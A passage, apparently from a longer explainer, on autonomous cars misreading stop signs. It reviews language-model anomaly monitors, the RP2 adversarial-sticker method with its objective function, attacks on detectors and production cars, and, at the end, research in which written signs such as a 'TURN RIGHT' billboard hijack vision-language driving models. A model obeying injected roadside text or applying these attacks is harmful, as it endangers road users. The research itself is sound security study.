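However, the scoring was generous, since a single alert at any moment while the billboard was in view counted as a success. On drives with only real stop signs, the monitor raised a false alarm in 9 percent of checks, or about once every six seconds at two checks a second. It once described a real stop sign as a picture on a billboard. A car that acted on this description would have run the sign, as Torchinsky feared.

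Most of these errors came from the step that turns images into words. When Elhafsi and colleagues gave the language model correct descriptions, it caught every pictured sign, and the false alarm rate on the ordinary stop-sign drives fell to 3 percent. A follow-up, *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024), again found that the method needed correct descriptions to overcome the object detector's mistakes.

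*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (Loukas, Bassir and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models on images of 12 real failures instead of simulations. One image showed a truck with stop signs printed on its back. All four models labeled the truck an anomaly, with confidence ranging from 14 to 95 percent. But the researchers had given the object detector the phrase "rear of a truck with printed graphics resembling stop signs" in advance, so it only had to match a description of the answer. The test also contained no ordinary scenes, so a model that always answered "anomaly" would have scored perfectly.

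Vision-language models take images directly, without a separate description step. In *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small one on real driving photographs, using labels that a larger model produced and people partly checked. It detected 90.8 percent of abnormal scenes and classified 93.8 percent of all images correctly. On a test set split evenly between normal and abnormal scenes, those figures imply false alarms on about 3 percent of normal scenes. The paper uses a stop sign on a billboard as an example of the problem, but the score covers all kinds of abnormal scenes, most of which involve vehicles, people or other movable objects.

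Speed is another obstacle. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) cut the time for one check from about 25 seconds to half a second, mainly by storing the model's numbers less precisely and using faster software. A car at 35 mph travels about 390 metres in 25 seconds and 8 metres in half a second. With another compression method, the model found only 10.6 percent of the anomalies on video.

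The most direct test of the billboard problem dates from November 2026. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope et al., 2026) describes a model that checks whether a car's reaction suited the scene, since a car should drive past a pictured stop sign without braking. The model predicts what the car should do from video that ends before the outcome, then compares the prediction with what the car did. In one clip, a car stops from about 45 mph for a stop sign painted on a billboard above a highway. The model had predicted that the car should continue, and it classified the stop as an error.

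The method was right on 83.0 percent of 235 clips, compared with 74.5 percent for the same model judging the whole video in one step. A closely related version caught 65 of 70 needless reactions like Weedman's, but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard, which are more dangerous. All the clips were computer-generated. Adejumo and colleagues instructed the model to distinguish real hazards from pictures, using wording they had picked from more than 30 versions by testing them on the same clips. The related version took a median of 46.9 seconds per clip, in which time a car at 35 mph travels more than 700 metres.

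## Stickers on real stop signs, and tests on cars on sale

A car can also get a real stop sign wrong. In an altered-sign attack, someone changes a sign that stands in its proper place so that a model misreads or misses it while people still read it correctly. The recognition fails in such an attack, whereas it worked at Weedman's billboard, which nobody had designed to mislead a car.

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) used a few black and white stickers to make a model classify a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign. The experiment did not involve a Tesla or any other car's software.

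### How RP2 designs a sticker

Researchers already knew that tiny changes to a digital image could make a neural network give the wrong answer. Fooling a network by changing a real object is harder. A camera may not register tiny changes, a printer cannot reproduce every colour, and an attacker can alter the sign but not its background. The distance and angle also change as a car approaches. Eykholt and colleagues wanted to know whether a single physical change to a sign could fool a model from many positions.

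Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), searches for the design δ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS(M·δ) + average of J(f(x + T(M·δ)), y*)

The design δ is a change in colour at each point of the image. The mask M sets the change to zero outside the sticker areas, so the change stays on the sign. The first term measures the size of the change, and the number λ sets that term's weight.

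The second term is a "non-printability score". For each colour in the design, it multiplies together the differences between that colour and every colour the printer can produce. If the printer can produce the colour exactly, one difference is zero and so is the product. Colours far from anything printable get a high score, which pushes the search away from them.

The third term makes the stickers fool the model. Here x is a photo of a stop sign, and T rotates and scales the stickers to fit the sign in that photo. The classifier f is a model that names the object in an image already cropped to it. The attacker wants the answer y*, in this case "Speed Limit 45", and J measures how far the classifier's answer is from it. RP2 averages J over photos taken from many distances and angles and in different light, so a design that works from only one spot scores badly.

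To choose where to put the stickers, the team first ran the search over the whole sign, with a penalty that favoured changing only a few points. The points that still changed showed where the classifier was most vulnerable. They then shaped the stickers to look like graffiti, which people tend to ignore.

### What the stickers did

In the lab, the team photographed the altered sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. The classifier's top answer was Speed Limit 45 every time, though sometimes by a small margin. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, it assigned a probability of 37 percent to Speed Limit 45 and 31 percent to a stop sign. Another design, which imitated graffiti of the words "love" and "hate", worked from 10 of the 15 positions.

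For the road test, the researchers fixed a phone to a car and drove toward the sign at up to 20 mph, filming from about 250 feet away until they passed it. They ran every tenth frame through the classifier, which labeled the altered sign as Speed Limit 45 in 84.8 percent of those frames. In the frames of an unaltered sign, it labeled the sign correctly every time.

The classifier was a small research model that distinguished 17 types of American sign and got 91 percent of its test images right. The researchers had built it, so RP2 could use its internal workings to improve the design, which an attacker could not easily do with a car's private software. They also cropped the images by hand so that the sign always filled the picture in the same way. When they cropped more randomly, the classifier still failed to recognise the stop sign in about 90 percent of cases, but gave the answer they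 wanted in about 70 percent.

### Do the stickers fool a detector?

A car has to detect a sign before it can read it. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran Eykholt's videos through two widely used object detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN. Both detected the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones.

Lu and colleagues thought the cropping explained the difference. A detector draws its own box around a sign and rarely places it exactly, so the sticker pattern keeps shifting within the box. A tight crop removes most of that variation. The research classifier also worked on images of only 32 by 32 pixels, while each prediction in YOLO used at least 64 by 64. A detector can also take the sign's surroundings into account. They said nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical sign, but did not claim it was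 impossible.

The original team extended its attack to object detectors within a year. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018), they targeted YOLO v2, which divides an image into 361 cells and proposes five boxes for each. They changed RP2 to search for stickers that lowered the highest stop-sign probability in any of these 1,805 boxes, while varying the sign's size and position. The detector missed the stickered sign in 85 percent of video frames in the lab and 63.5 percent outdoors.

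The outdoor result partly supports Lu's concern about changing conditions. A poster covering the whole sign, designed to fool YOLO, also hid the sign from Faster R-CNN in 85.9 percent of lab frames but only 40.2 percent of outdoor frames. Eykholt and colleagues report success at distances of up to 30 feet, which a car at 35 mph covers in about 0.6 seconds. Hard braking from that speed takes roughly 60 feet, so to stop in time, a car must detect the sign before it comes within the range of these tests.

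*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) raises the more practical objection that anyone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it over, which takes much less effort and expertise than RP2. Self-driving cars already have to cope with signs that have blown down or were never installed. The paper also mentions pedestrians wearing shirts with road signs on them, which Jason Carr tried with Waymo's cars six years later.

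The objection is convincing about what a vandal would do. But stickers have one advantage for an attacker because people can still read the sign, so they have less reason to report it. A driver supervising an assistance system can also still read the sign and see that the car should stop.

### Tests on production cars

Researchers at the security company McAfee fooled two Teslas, a 2016 Model S and a 2016 Model X with Mobileye cameras, by sticking a strip of tape across the middle of the 3 on a 35 mph sign. The car read the limit as 85 and began to accelerate under cruise control, according to Fortune (2020). The driver slowed it safely. The same method reportedly failed on newer versions of both cars, according to ITPro's *McAfee researchers trick Tesla autopilot with a strip of tape*, and Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's hardware by then. The result is therefore weak evidence about the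 cars that received Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control a few months later.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had also reported a successful attack on a production car's sign recognition. But success on one car doesn't show how often such attacks work across the cars on sale.

Ningfei Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, tested published attack methods, including the detector version of RP2, on four car models in 30 combinations. UC Irvine (2025) described the work as the first large-scale evaluation of sign recognition in top-selling car brands. The attacks had no effect in 28 of the combinations. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent reported in the original papers.

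Of the 30 combinations, 28 scored zero, so an average of 6.67 percent means that the other two succeeded every time. Most of the attacks did not carry over to cars on sale, but one that did could be completely reliable. Wang and colleagues did not name the car models, so their results cannot be used to judge Tesla or any other company.

UC Irvine's announcement sounds more alarming. In it, Wang says that anyone could foil such systems using only a colour printer and a computer with a graphics card. That equipment is enough to make the stickers, but most of the stickers did not work. The announcement also says that attacks can make nonexistent signs appear, which could be taken to mean that the team had done this to the cars. On the cars, Wang and colleagues tried only hiding attacks, which make a real sign go undetected. Their conclusions about appearing attacks, in which a system detects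 a nonexistent sign, came from analysing how the cars handle signs over time.

### Why hiding a sign is difficult

Wang and colleagues think one major reason for the low success rate is spatial memorization, which is common in cars on sale. A car with this design keeps a detected sign in memory until it has passed the sign's location. This is useful because a truck may block the camera's view of a sign that still applies. It also means that to hide a sign, an attacker has to keep it hidden during the whole approach, while an attacker creating a false sign may need to succeed only once.

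Suppose a car has 50 independent chances to detect a sign, and a single detection is enough. If the detector accepts a false sign only 5 percent of the time, the car registers it with probability 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 percent. If stickers hide a real sign 90 percent of the time, it stays hidden for all 50 chances with probability 0.9^50, or about 0.5 percent. To hide it on half of all approaches, the stickers would have to work 98.6 percent of the time.

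Eykholt and colleagues had expected a car to take a majority vote over several frames, so stickers that worked in 84.8 percent of frames would usually fool it. With spatial memorization, however, recognizing the sign in the remaining frames can be enough for the car to stop.

Real video frames are not independent, so these figures only illustrate the effect. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a sticker that works in one will probably work in the next. If the 50 frames amount to only five independent chances, the car registers the false sign 23 percent of the time and misses the real one 59 percent of the time. Strong correlation between frames could also explain why two of the combinations reached 100 percent.

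The odds also depend on how many detections a car requires. If it registers a sign only after three detections in a row, the false sign in the 50-chance example fools the car about 0.6 percent of the time, and the real sign stays hidden about 96 percent of the time. The Tesla in the phantom experiments detected a sign reliably only after it had been visible for about 416 milliseconds, which suggests that a single frame was not always enough.

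Cars that register stop signs quickly and then remember them are therefore easier to trick into stopping needlessly than into missing a real sign. Wang told UC Irvine that the design made faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected".

Tesla has not disclosed whether its cars keep every detected sign in memory until they pass it. The Burger King video is weak evidence that they did not in 2020, because the car began to slow and then carried on. If it had remembered the sign, it would have completed the stop unless the driver overrode it.

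### Logos designed to look like signs

*Rogue Signs* (2018) describes an early "appearing" attack, a deliberate version of the Burger King error. The researchers altered logos and adverts so that a model would classify them as traffic signs. They printed the designs as 30-inch posters, put them on a pole and drove towards them at about 10 mph with a camera behind the windscreen. Their research model classified the altered logos as the intended signs in 56.6 percent of the frames in which it detected them.

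Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of attack on two production cars in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. They used an image generator to make pictures that resembled logos or graffiti, and drove each car past them ten times in each set-up. Between runs they moved the car away to clear its memory of the sign. The cars displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a children-crossing warning in 97 percent of runs.

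This rate is much higher than the one Wang and colleagues found for hiding attacks, as one would expect if the cars remember signs. But the two studies used different attacks and signs, so memory may not explain the whole difference. Ma and colleagues also counted a run as a success if the sign appeared on the car's display, even if the car didn't change speed. One of the cars could not detect stop signs. The team showed false stop signs to research detectors in the physical world, but tested their effect on driving only in simulation, where the car stopped in all ten runs.

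The pictures were also somewhat conspicuous. In a survey of 121 people, 21 percent thought the pictures showed a real sign, and only 41 percent thought the pictures were likely to appear in daily life.

Ma and colleagues also compared what people and models rely on. They generated stop-sign pictures with one feature missing and placed them in digital scenes. People recognised only 19 percent of the pictures without text as stop signs, while the models recognised 82 percent. The models' rate fell to 69 percent without the colour and 62 percent without the shape, so they depended more on shape and colour than on the word. If Tesla's detector had the same weakness in 2020, this would help explain the Burger King error.

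The researchers suggest training models to rely more on text. This might stop a car from braking for a restaurant logo, but it would not help with a billboard that shows a complete stop sign. Other defences had serious drawbacks. One reduced the attack's success rate to 44 percent, but the model then detected only 4 percent of genuine signs.

### Driving models that obey written text

Some newer research systems use vision-language models to decide what a vehicle should do. These models can follow written instructions, so text in the street can influence them even if it does not look like a traffic sign.

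Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested this with signs that people can read as easily as the model can. Their method adjusts a sign's wording and appearance without needing access to the model's internals. It succeeded in up to 81.8 percent of tests on DriveLM, a research system for autonomous driving, and in more than 87 percent in some tests with a real robotic vehicle. They did not test a commercial car.

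Showing a model a sign with a command on it often failed to change its decision. In one scene, DriveLM correctly chose to stop for pedestrians despite a sign that read "Proceed". When Burbano and colleagues changed the sign's colours but kept the word, the model chose to drive on. Its decision therefore depended on the sign's colours, which should not matter.

*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes a close parallel to Weedman's billboard. The researchers edited real street scenes and gave them to a driving model with a user's instruction. When the user asked it to drive ahead and a roadside billboard read "TURN RIGHT", the model turned right. In another scene, it drove forward despite a real "Road Closed" sign. These are individual examples, so they do not show how often the model makes either mistake.

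Such errors complicate the proposal to use language models as a check on billboards. A model that can recognise a billboard may still follow what is written on it. Instructing it to ignore all text by the road would make it ignore "Road Closed" signs as well.
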